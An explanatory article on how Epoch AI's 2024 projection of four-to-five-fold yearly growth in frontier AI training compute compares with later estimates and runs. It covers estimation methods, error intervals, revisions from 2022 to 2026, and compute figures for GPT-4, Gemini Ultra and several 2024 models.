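# How Epoch AI's estimate of four-to-five-fold yearly growth in AI training compute has held up

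## What Epoch AI projected and how the size of a training run is estimated

Modern AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, get their abilities from training. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of text or images for weeks or months, and after each batch of data they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used in its final training run. This excludes experiments, failed runs and the computing later used to answer users. People in the field write the totals in powers of ten. For example, OpenAI used roughly 3e23 FLOP, or 3 followed by 23 zeros, to train GPT-3, the language model it released in late May 2020.

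The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,500 AI models and estimates the training compute of as many as it can. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Filan (2024), in *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that scale is one of the best predictors of a model's performance and that training compute is the best measure of scale Epoch has found. Regulators have other reasons to use training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, that a cloud provider can verify it without disclosing trade secrets, and that it rises with cost, so a rule based on it mostly spares small developers. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, noted that the EU AI Act and the US executive order then in force both tied reporting requirements to compute thresholds.

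Compute is only a proxy for ability, though. Sevilla also told Filan that better training techniques were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third of the previous year's level each year. At that pace a newer model can easily beat an older, larger one, so growth in ability has to be checked separately from growth in compute.

### The projection

*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, which Sevilla and his colleague Edu Roldán published in May 2024, tentatively concluded that a factor of four to five a year best described recent growth. The figure covered both notable and frontier models. Under the criteria used at the time, a model was notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-recognised benchmark, it was historically important, or it ran in a product with significant use. A frontier model was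 among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI found similar recent growth rates for the largest language models and for the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI.

Epoch recommended the same 4-5x as "a baseline for expectations of growth in the future", before a forecaster considers possible bottlenecks or speed-ups. It thought the rate would probably hold in the near future, absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs, but gave no end date. The 4-5x range rounds off the central estimates of several separate fits and is not an error bar. Some of those fits had much wider intervals.

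Epoch has since changed both definitions. It now flags a model as frontier if it was in the top five at release, although the database's question-and-answer page still gives the top ten. This probably matters little, because in May 2024 Epoch tried every cut-off from the single largest model to the top 20 and found the growth rate fairly stable. The change to notable models is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* raises the citation threshold to 5,000 and adds a training cost threshold of $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. A model can now be notable simply because it was expensive to train, so a growth rate for notable models computed today covers a somewhat different set of models from the 2024 rate.

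Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, took the lower rate, about 4x a year, and asked whether it was technically possible to sustain it for the rest of the decade. That rate is faster than the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (2x a year in the 1980s) or human genome sequencing (3.3x a year between 2008 and 2015). The largest training runs at the time used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of 4x growth would multiply that by 4^6, or 4,096, to give 2e29 FLOP. A run of that size would use roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is about how much GPT-4's compute exceeded GPT-2's.

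Epoch then worked out the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030, with 80% intervals:

- electric power, for a run spread over several data centres: 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP
- chip manufacturing: 1e29 to 5e30
- training data: 6e28 to 2e32
- latency, the unavoidable delay as each step of the calculation waits for the one before: 3e30 to 1e32

Epoch expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second. The 2e29 figure lies inside the intervals for power, chips and data, so "likely feasible", Epoch's phrase, is about as strong a claim as the analysis supports. Epoch did not forecast whether anyone would train such a model, which depended on developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

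### Counting operations, counting chips, reading test scores

Most developers of the largest models no longer publish their training compute. Sevilla told Filan that estimating it is detective work, which involves finding out which cluster and chips were used and for how long. Epoch AI has a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models (38%) in one version of its database. When the developer hasn't stated the figure, Epoch AI gets it in three main ways.

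The method that Epoch prefers, where the details are public, is to count the operations from the model's design. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual formula for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and a developer who trains on the same data more than once multiplies the token count by the number of passes. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count.

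For example, Meta trained Llama 2 70B, a well-documented model from 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. The model has 70 billion parameters, so the formula gives an estimate of 6 × 7e10 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP.

The hardware estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For Llama 2 70B, Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which peaks at about 3.12e14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7e23 FLOP, within 10% of the estimate from parameters and tokens.

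Agreement this close requires a developer to disclose as much as Meta did. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI said only that training took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. Epoch assumed a 16-bit number format and 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1e21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35e22. For a run at a secretive company, an outsider may also have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run, often from leaks or press reports, and an error in either changes the estimate proportionally.

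Two of Epoch's conventions affect every figure. Epoch counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although a chip performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so switching to 8-bit raises measured compute without any extra hardware. Epoch's documentation is also slightly inconsistent about training done after the main run. The field definition includes fine-tuning in the total, while the estimation guide assigns it to a separate column. This made little difference for GPT-3, but it matters more for models whose developers use a lot of compute at that later stage.

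When neither design nor hardware is public, Epoch falls back on benchmark imputation, which infers a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI used it in its search for models above 1e25 FLOP, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models of known compute and for the models in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using the models of known compute.
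3. For the unknown model, read off the compute at which each curve reaches its score.
4. Take the median of these values across all the benchmarks.

Epoch checked this method with a leave-one-out test. It hid the true compute of one known model, fitted the curves on the rest, estimated the hidden value, and repeated this for other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Some were close (Alibaba's Qwen-2, estimated at 3.4e24 against a true 3.0e24) and others were far off (DeepSeek-v2, estimated at 4.6e24 against a true 1.0e24).

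The average error is probably larger for the models whose training compute people most want to know. The largest held-out model that Epoch lists took 3.8e25 FLOP, so estimating anything bigger means extending the curves beyond the data. Training methods also keep improving, which makes newer models look as if they used more compute than they did. Epoch tried to limit this by fitting only on models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it declined to impute a value for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model was too recent for the curves. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computing while they answer. More fundamentally, imputed estimates are weak evidence that compute grew, because they rely on the assumption that better scores reflect more compute.

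### How wrong an estimate can be

Epoch AI labels each record in its database with a confidence class. According to its *Changelog*, the class has stood for a 90% interval since June 2024. The factors below are those in Epoch AI's estimation guide, and the last two columns convert each error into months of growth.

| Class | 90% interval | Months of growth at 4x a year | Months of growth at 5x a year |
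|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | 9.5 | 8 |
| Likely | 10x either way | 20 | 17 |
| Speculative | 31x either way | 30 | 26 |

Epoch labels an estimate Confident if the run is fully reported or if only the utilisation is missing. An unreported number format can be enough to move an estimate to Likely. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and the training time are Speculative, and Epoch's example is GPT-4. The label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its label indicates. Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP uses different labels, "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", with no stated error factors, and GPT-4 is Low-precision there. For Google's Gemini Ultra, where hardware and benchmark estimates roughly agreed, Sevilla said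 the figure "could be off by a factor of five".

### The projection band

In May 2024, Epoch's starting point for comparing the projection with actual runs was GPT-3, which it called the largest model at the start of the decade. The same starting point works for later dates. The projected size of a training run is 3e23 × 4^t FLOP at the lower growth rate and 3e23 × 5^t FLOP at the higher one, where t is the number of years since late May 2020. The projection band is the range between these two values.

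The middle of February 2025 is about 4.73 years after late May 2020, so t is 4.73. At 4x a year, compute grows by a factor of 4^4.73, or about 704, and 704 × 3e23 is 2.1e26 FLOP. At 5x a year, the factor is 5^4.73, or about 2,024, which gives 6.1e26 FLOP. The same calculation gives the figures for the other dates.

| Date | t | At 4x a year (FLOP) | At 5x a year (FLOP) | Top of band ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
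| March 2023 | 2.79 | 1.4e25 | 2.7e25 | 1.9 |
| December 2023 | 3.53 | 4.0e25 | 8.8e25 | 2.2 |
| December 2024 | 4.53 | 1.6e26 | 4.4e26 | 2.7 |
| February 2025 | 4.73 | 2.1e26 | 6.1e26 | 2.9 |
| July 2025 | 5.12 | 3.6e26 | 1.1e27 | 3.1 |
| December 2026 | 6.50 | 2.5e27 | 1.0e28 | 4.3 |

The difference between 4x and 5x yearly growth is small compared with the errors in the estimates. Suppose a run in February 2025 was exactly on the 4x line, but an outsider overestimated its compute by a factor of three, which is within the range for a Confident record. The growth rate since GPT-3 would then appear to be 5.05x a year. One run is therefore not enough to distinguish 4x from 5x growth, but it can be enough to show that growth was well outside that range. Allowing for a factor of three either way, the estimate for the largest run in February 2025 would have to be below about 7e25 FLOP or above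 about 1.8e27 FLOP to show this.

GPT-3 was trained with more compute than any earlier model, so the band is a projection for runs that also set a record. A model that falls below the band doesn't count against the projection if another developer has already released one inside it.

A projection also depends on its starting point. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would have reached about 1.1e26 FLOP by August 2024, but Epoch began its extrapolation to 2030 that month from 5e25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run it then knew of. Both projections grow 4x a year, so the first stays about twice as high as the second.

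Dating the models adds a smaller error. Epoch uses a model's public release date because the start of training is often unknown, and a one-month delay in release shifts the projected size by 12 to 14%. Sevilla told Filan to expect models inside the companies to be perhaps two or even four times larger than the public ones, so the band describes public models.

### Which runs can test it

Epoch AI made a comparison of this kind in May 2024. Projecting from GPT-3, it got 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4e25 to 8e25 FLOP for December 2023, when Gemini Ultra came out. Its estimates for the two models fell inside those ranges. But the dataset behind the 4-5x figure ran to May 2024 and included both models, which makes this an in-sample check. A line usually passes near the points it was fitted to, so the match is little evidence of where the next point will fall.

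Epoch was open about this and also worked out what it would have projected using only data from before GPT-3, which was growth of anywhere from 3x to 7x a year. Extended to March 2023, those rates give 6e24 to 7e25 FLOP, a range that includes GPT-4 but is wide enough to include many other outcomes. Extended to February 2025, they give about 5e25 to 3e27 FLOP.

Only runs that became public after May 2024 are out-of-sample, so only they can test the projection as a prediction. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had already written that if compute kept growing 4x a year, the top models would pass 1e26 FLOP before the end of the year. The projected range starting from GPT-3 also reaches that size in 2024, in January at 5x a year and in August at 4x.

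## How the growth estimate was revised between 2022 and 2026

Epoch AI's May 2024 estimate of 4-5x a year updated an older one, and Epoch has published several newer estimates since. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fitted growth rates to 123 models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and that dataset later grew into Epoch AI's database. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* put growth at 4.8x a year. The 5 November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gave 5x.

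The table lists these and the other main published rates. They vary from 2.3x to 9.5x a year, mainly because they describe different groups of models over different periods. Intervals are at the 90% level unless the table gives another.

| Source | Period | Models | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010 to Feb 2022 | all (98) | 4.4x | 3.8x to 5.3x (95%) |
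| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Sept 2015 to Feb 2022 | large-scale (16) | 2.3x | 1.6x to 3.0x (95%) |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | notable | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | notable | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | frontier (top ten) | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | 2018 to May 2024 | frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
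| Epoch AI, May 2024 | June 2017 to May 2024 | notable language models | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | mid-2020 to May 2024 | top ten language models | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | Aug 2017 to May 2024 | OpenAI's top models | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | July 2012 to May 2024 | Google DeepMind's top models | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | July 2015 to May 2024 | Meta AI's top models | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |
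| Epoch AI, by Sept 2025 | since 2018 | frontier (top ten) | 4.2x | 3.7x to 4.6x (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | since 2020 | top five language models (42) | 4.8x | 4.1x to 5.6x |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | since 2010 | notable (428) | 4.4x in the headline, 4.7x in the results | 4.3x to 5.2x |
| Epoch AI, Nov 2026 | since 2020 | top five language models | 5x | 4x to 6x |

Epoch AI labels the intervals for Meta and the top ten language models as 90% in one place and 80% in another. The interval in the last row comes from the summary of findings on Epoch's website.

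### Two rates from one dataset

Before 2022, researchers disagreed widely about how fast training compute was growing. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found, from 15 systems, that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had since stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years (under 1.4x a year). GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind built in 2017. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3.

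Sevilla and colleagues thought both analyses had too few models and mixed two kinds of project. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest of the field used. Across all their models from 2010 on, compute doubled every 5.6 months, which is growth of 4.4x a year. For the 16 large-scale models alone, it doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3x a year.

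The team separated large-scale models from ordinary ones partly by judgement. It first marked the models that stood out on the plot, then chose a threshold that reproduced that selection. A model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models from around the same time. Lower thresholds made little difference to the estimate, giving growth rates of 2.0x to 2.2x.

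Changing the starting date had more effect. Counting only large-scale models since December 2017 gave a doubling time of 8.7 months, or 2.6x growth a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.8x to 4.7x. So the paper's data didn't rule out 4x yearly growth among these models.

The team cautioned that the slowdown suggested by the 2.3x figure might be noise and that it wasn't confident in the distinction between the two groups. It also offered possible causes in case the slowdown was real: the chip shortage of 2020-22, the difficulty of building very large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies had kept private.

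### The change to a running top ten

By May 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, more than three times as many as in 2022. It also changed how it identified the largest models. The old rule compared each model with the average of its contemporaries, so adding many small models to the database could lower the average and allow more models to qualify. The new rule selects the ten largest models at any given time, however many small ones there are.

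Epoch applied both the old and new definitions of a large model to the same data, from 2010 to May 2024. The old definition gave growth of 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x) and the new one 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). The intervals don't overlap, even though only the definition had changed. After five years, training compute would be six times as high at the faster rate as at the slower one.

It is harder to say how much of the rise from 2.3x in 2022 to 4.2x in 2024 came from the new rule, because the 2024 estimate also starts later, includes two more years of data, and excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. A fair comparison would need a rate under the old rule for the years since 2018, which Epoch didn't publish.

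Epoch AI's later switch from the top ten to the top five had much less effect. In the May 2024 data, the growth rate since 2010 was 5.3x for both, and every cut-off from the top five to the top 20 gave between 5.15x and 5.44x. Epoch later compared the top five, ten and 15 since 2018 and again found no statistically significant difference.

However, growth rates have been published only for cut-offs of five or more, and the single largest run may follow a different trend. Sevilla and colleagues had advised against fitting lines to record runs because a few unusually large projects dominate them. Their own fit to record runs after 2015 gave a doubling time of one year (2x a year) with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and about 7.5 months (about 3x a year) without them.

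### The slowdown around 2018

A single trend line from 2010 to 2024 also obscures a slowdown in growth. In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) analyzed only the models in Epoch's data that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line that bends to a slower growth rate fitted these models much better than a straight one.

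Lohn compared the two lines with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The line with the bend scored better by 32 points, and he counted a difference of five to ten points as strong evidence.

Lohn's explanation was mostly economic. Each gain in performance cost more than the last, and companies seemed more reluctant to pay. About 250 days had passed between OpenAI's first and second GPT models, 500 between the second and third, and 1,000 between the third and fourth, and in mid-2023 OpenAI said it wasn't yet training GPT-5. Lohn thought developers could still train much larger models, but probably not large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s.

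Epoch AI replied in May 2024 that Lohn's selection rule was more sensitive to outliers than a running top ten, but growth also slowed under Epoch's own rule. Frontier compute had grown 6.9x a year before GPT-3, and Epoch's preferred fit showed growth slowing to 4.2x a year around 2018. Epoch therefore accepted that growth had slowed, and disagreed mainly about whether it was still slowing, since it saw steady growth of about 4x a year in recent years.

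The exact rate after 2018 depends on two choices. One is whether to include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The other is the shape of the line: the two halves can meet at a bend, or the second half can start at a new level, with a jump between them. Epoch's results for the four combinations, with 90% intervals, were:

| | Line with a bend | Line with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| With the two AlphaGo systems | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.35x (3.7x to 5.3x) |
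| Without them | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

Epoch left the AlphaGo systems out because they are unusual. They learned to play Go by reinforcement learning, and most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Both date from 2017 and were far larger than anything else at the time, so they make growth before 2018 look faster and growth afterwards look slower. In its text Epoch gives 3.3x as the recent rate with them included. By its own scores, though, the line with a jump fits that data better, by about six points, and its rate is 4.35x. If one uses the better-scoring line in each case, the AlphaGo systems hardly change the answer. (Without them, the bend wins by less than two points, which is too little to choose between the lines.)

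The AlphaGo estimates have also changed. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies about 2e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but the model list behind Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for notable models gives 6.5e20, about 300 times less. Epoch doesn't explain the difference there, but leaving out the simulated games could explain it. At 6.5e20 FLOP, AlphaGo Zero used a tenth as much compute as a translation system that Google released a year earlier, and it is no longer an outlier.

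Epoch wasn't sure what caused the slowdown either. It suggested that until about 2018 most experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. If that is right, growth slowed once, to a pace that developers could sustain. Lohn's explanation gives more reason to expect further slowing, because the costs keep rising. But he gave no growth rate for the years after the bend, so later runs are only a rough test of his view.

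Epoch found no convincing evidence that growth had sped up or slowed down for notable models as a whole. It couldn't rule out a speedup, but the data provided almost no information about its size or timing. The change could have happened anytime between late 2013 and late 2023.

### Language models and individual companies

The highest rate in the table, 9.5x a year, is for notable language models since June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI's explanation was that language models started out much smaller than the largest game-playing and vision systems, caught up quickly, and became the largest models of any kind. Among the top ten language models, growth slowed around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out, and was 5.0x a year from then on. A trend line that included a jump gave 6.7x for the same years. Epoch chose 5x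 as its summary figure but said the evidence was also consistent with growth of up to 7x.

The growth rates for individual companies add only weak support. OpenAI's interval, for example, runs from 2.5x to 10.2x a year. Its rate also depends on which models are counted. For the flagship GPT models alone, Epoch got 10.9x, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x, but that estimate used only five models. Google DeepMind's 4.9x comes from fitting one straight line to the trend since 2012. Allowing a bend in 2018 would lower its recent rate to 3.5x.

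### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

The estimate for frontier models of all kinds changed little after May 2024. When Epoch AI broke down growth since 2018 into its causes (more chips, better chips and longer training), it again found that total compute grew 4.2x a year. The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* described frontier growth as "around 4x/year" and growth among notable models as 4.4x.

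A separate Epoch AI page also used the 4.4x figure for notable models as its headline, but its results gave 4.7x for a dataset running to September 2025. Epoch may have updated the results without changing the headline. The headline rate is still within the interval.

Epoch again changed what it was measuring when it raised its estimate from "4-5x" to 5x. The 4.8x estimate of 2025 and the 5x on the dashboard cover only language models since 2020. The closest match from May 2024 is the 5.0x for top language models since mid-2020, so this rate has hardly changed in two years. Starting in January 2020 may raise the newer estimates slightly, because language models were still catching up with the frontier early that year.

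The 5x yearly growth rate shown on the dashboard in November 2026 also probably contains little information about 2026 models. According to Epoch AI, the compute trend among the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that takes 5.7 years, so a trend starting in January 2020 would reach it around September 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

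These later fits also do not test the 2024 projection the way a new model does, because each one mixes models from before and after May 2024, and the older models keep the trend line close to where it was.

### What the intervals cover

Most of the intervals come from bootstrapping. For a list of 300 models, the analyst draws 300 at random, with repeats allowed, fits a line to them and records the growth rate. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 90% of the recorded rates is the 90% interval. This measures how much the growth estimate depends on which models are in the database. For notable models in 2025, Epoch AI instead used the standard error of the regression, which reflects the same scatter of models around the line.

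Sevilla and colleagues also allowed for errors in the compute estimates by multiplying each estimate, in every draw, by a random number between one half and two. They chose that range because two estimation methods had differed by about a factor of two on the same models. But they picked a separate number for each model, so most of the errors cancelled out.

A worked example shows when errors cancel and when they don't. Suppose compute really grows 4x a year for five years, a factor of 1,024, and an analyst overestimates the last run by a factor of three. If the analyst uses only the first and last runs, the growth rate comes out as

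(3 × 1,024)^(1/5) = 5.0x a year

An underestimate by the same factor would give 3.2x. A fitted line is less sensitive, because the last run is one point among many. The same overestimate gives 4.5x with ten models spread evenly over the five years, and 4.1x with 42 models, the number in Epoch's 2025 fit.

Now suppose instead that the estimates for the later 21 of the 42 models are all too high by a factor of two. The fitted rate becomes 4.9x, and adding more models with the same error doesn't help. Bootstrapping doesn't reveal the problem, because the error is in every draw. (If all 42 estimates were too high by the same factor, the line would move up without getting steeper, and the growth rate would be unaffected.)

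There is some reason to worry about an error of this kind. Developers published much more about the largest models of 2020 than about those of 2025, so the recent estimates rely more on assumptions about hardware and training time. Estimates inferred from test scores also tend to be too high for newer models. Epoch AI states that it assumes unbiased estimates in its fit for notable models.

Bootstrapping also treats every model as separate evidence, although some models share most of their training compute. Google built Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM on top of PaLM, and Epoch's list of notable models has a 2022 entry for each of the four, with between 2.5e24 and 2.7e24 FLOP each. Nearly all of that compute is one training run counted four times. This probably makes the intervals somewhat too narrow.

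A short period of data leaves the growth rate very uncertain. In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted a line to only the notable models released since the 2022 paper. The central estimate was 4.4x a year, the same as before, and Epoch took this as a sign that the trend had held. But the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, which over those two and a quarter years allows total growth of anywhere from 2.5-fold to about 260-fold. The data were consistent with the old rate, but also with 2.3x or 10x a year.

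This is partly because notable models vary so much in size. In the 2025 fits, release date accounted for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute among notable models, and 91% among the top five language models.

### What 2.3x a year would have predicted for 2025

The 2022 rates can be checked against models trained after the paper came out. The paper's trend for record runs ended at about 1e24 FLOP, which is the figure Epoch AI's later list gives for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, released by the Chinese company Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory on 23 December 2021. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 3.15 years later, on 17 February 2025, and Epoch estimates that it took 3.5e26 FLOP to train. At 2.3x a year, the forecast for that date would have been 1e24 × 2.3^3.15, or 1.4e25 FLOP.

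| Growth rate from the 2022 paper | Forecast for February 2025 (FLOP) | Grok 3 estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (low end, large-scale models) | 4.4e24 | 80 |
| 2.3x (large-scale models) | 1.4e25 | 25 |
| 3.0x (high end, large-scale models) | 3.2e25 | 11 |
| 4.4x (all models) | 1.1e26 | 3.3 |

The 2.3x rate is probably too low even if the Grok 3 estimate is wrong. If the estimate were three times too high, Grok 3 would still be more than three times as large as the forecast at the high end of the interval. Using a different starting point doesn't change this conclusion. Epoch's list now has one larger model from 2021, Google's FLAN 137B, at 2.0e24 FLOP. Growth of 3.0x a year from there gives 8.9e25 FLOP, about a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3.

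The rate for all models held up much better than the large-scale rate, even though the question was about the largest models. It was based on 98 models spread over 12 years, while the large-scale rate was based on 16 models over a little more than six years.

The small sample only partly explains the 2.3x figure. Excluding FLAN, the largest training run grew by only about 2.1x a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021, then by about 12x a year over the next 15 months, up to the release of GPT-4.

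## GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the absence of a larger model in 2024

The jump at the end of that period was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute. Epoch AI estimates the compute at 2.1e25 FLOP from the cluster and the length of the training run, relying on secondhand reports for both.

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the training time at 90 to 100 days. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, according to Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Unconfirmed reports put the cluster at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At peak speed for 95 days, that many chips would perform

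25,000 × 3.12e14 × 95 × 86,400 = 6.4e25 FLOP

so an estimate of 2.1e25 implies a utilisation of about 33%. The usual 30 to 50% would give 1.9e25 to 3.2e25 FLOP. These numbers fit together, but they are only as good as the leaks. If OpenAI used half as many chips, the estimate halves too.

It is less clear how wide the error bars should be. The Speculative label that Epoch AI gives GPT-4 would allow anything from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. That seems too wide, since the bottom of the range is barely twice GPT-3's compute. Cottier and colleagues treated the chip-hours of a training run as uncertain by a factor of three. For GPT-4, that would give a range of 7e24 to 6.3e25 FLOP, which is probably more realistic.

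Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and disclosed only slightly more. Its technical report, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, mentioned "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators" (TPUs are Google's own AI chips). Sevilla told Filan that, for the hardware estimate, Epoch guessed the number of chips and the length of the training run from what it knew of Google's resources. Epoch combined this estimate with one imputed from benchmark results and arrived at about 5e25 FLOP. Applying Sevilla's "factor of five" in either direction gives a range of 1e25 to 2.5e26 FLOP.

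The compute total depends heavily on the length of the run. Unconfirmed reports of the fleet's size range from about 57,000 to 77,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, a fleet of that size performs 1.6e25 to 2.2e25 FLOP a month, so it would reach 5e25 in two to three months. If Google trained for six months instead, the total would be 1.0e26 to 1.3e26 FLOP.

### How much the match with GPT-3's trend line proves

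Running Epoch's May 2024 projection from GPT-3 in reverse gives the growth rate that each model implies. For GPT-4, which came out 2.79 years after GPT-3, it is

(2.1e25 ÷ 3e23)^(1/2.79) = 70^(1/2.79) = 4.6x a year

The table compares the two models with Epoch AI's rounded projections at 4x and 5x yearly growth, and with projections at the two rates Epoch AI estimated from data that ended before GPT-3.

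| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at 3.2x a year (notable models before GPT-3) | 7.7e24 | 1.8e25 |
| Projection at 4x | 1e25 | 4e25 |
| Projection at 5x | 3e25 | 8e25 |
| Projection at 6.9x (frontier models before GPT-3) | 6.6e25 | 2.7e26 |
| Epoch's estimate | 2.1e25 | 5.0e25 |
| Implied growth since GPT-3 | 4.6x | 4.3x |
| Implied growth if the estimate is off by 3x (GPT-4) or 5x (Gemini) | 3.1x to 6.8x | 2.7x to 6.7x |

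The match looks good, but it is an in-sample check. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had no fit that pointed to 4-5x, because the 90% intervals for yearly growth before GPT-3 were 2.7x to 3.8x for notable models and 5.9x to 8.0x for frontier models.

Someone predicting the compute of the largest models should presumably use the trend among the largest models, but that would have given worse forecasts than the trend among notable models. Growth of 6.9x a year would have led to an overestimate by a factor of about three for GPT-4 and more than five for Gemini Ultra. Even the low end of that interval, 5.9x, gives 1.6e26 FLOP for December 2023, three times Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra. Forecasts using the rate for notable models would have been too low by a factor of 2.7 for both models. The geometric mean of the two rates, 3.2x and 6.9x, is 4.7x, and a forecaster who used it would have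 done very well, but mostly by luck.

GPT-4 also falls within the projection band partly because of its release date. If OpenAI had released the model when it finished training in August 2022, it would have been two to three times above the band. Using release dates is still reasonable, because GPT-3's date is a release date too. But the seven months between GPT-4's training and release had nothing to do with how fast compute was growing, and at 4x a year the projection rises by a factor of 2.2 in that time.

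So the match shows that 4-5x is a fair description of growth from 2020 to 2023. It provides little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted that growth, or whether it would continue.

### The models of 2024

These are Epoch AI's estimates for five of the main models released in 2024. The precision labels come from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Label |
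|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | February | 1.6e25 | test scores | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May | 3.8e25 | test scores | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June | 3.6e25 | test scores | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July | 3.8e25 | parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August | 3.0e25 | hardware, training time and company statements | High-precision |

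The Llama figure is the most reliable because Meta published the sizes of the model and its training data. For a model with 405 billion parameters, 3.8e25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Grok-2 has the same label, although its estimate depends partly on public statements by xAI and Elon Musk.

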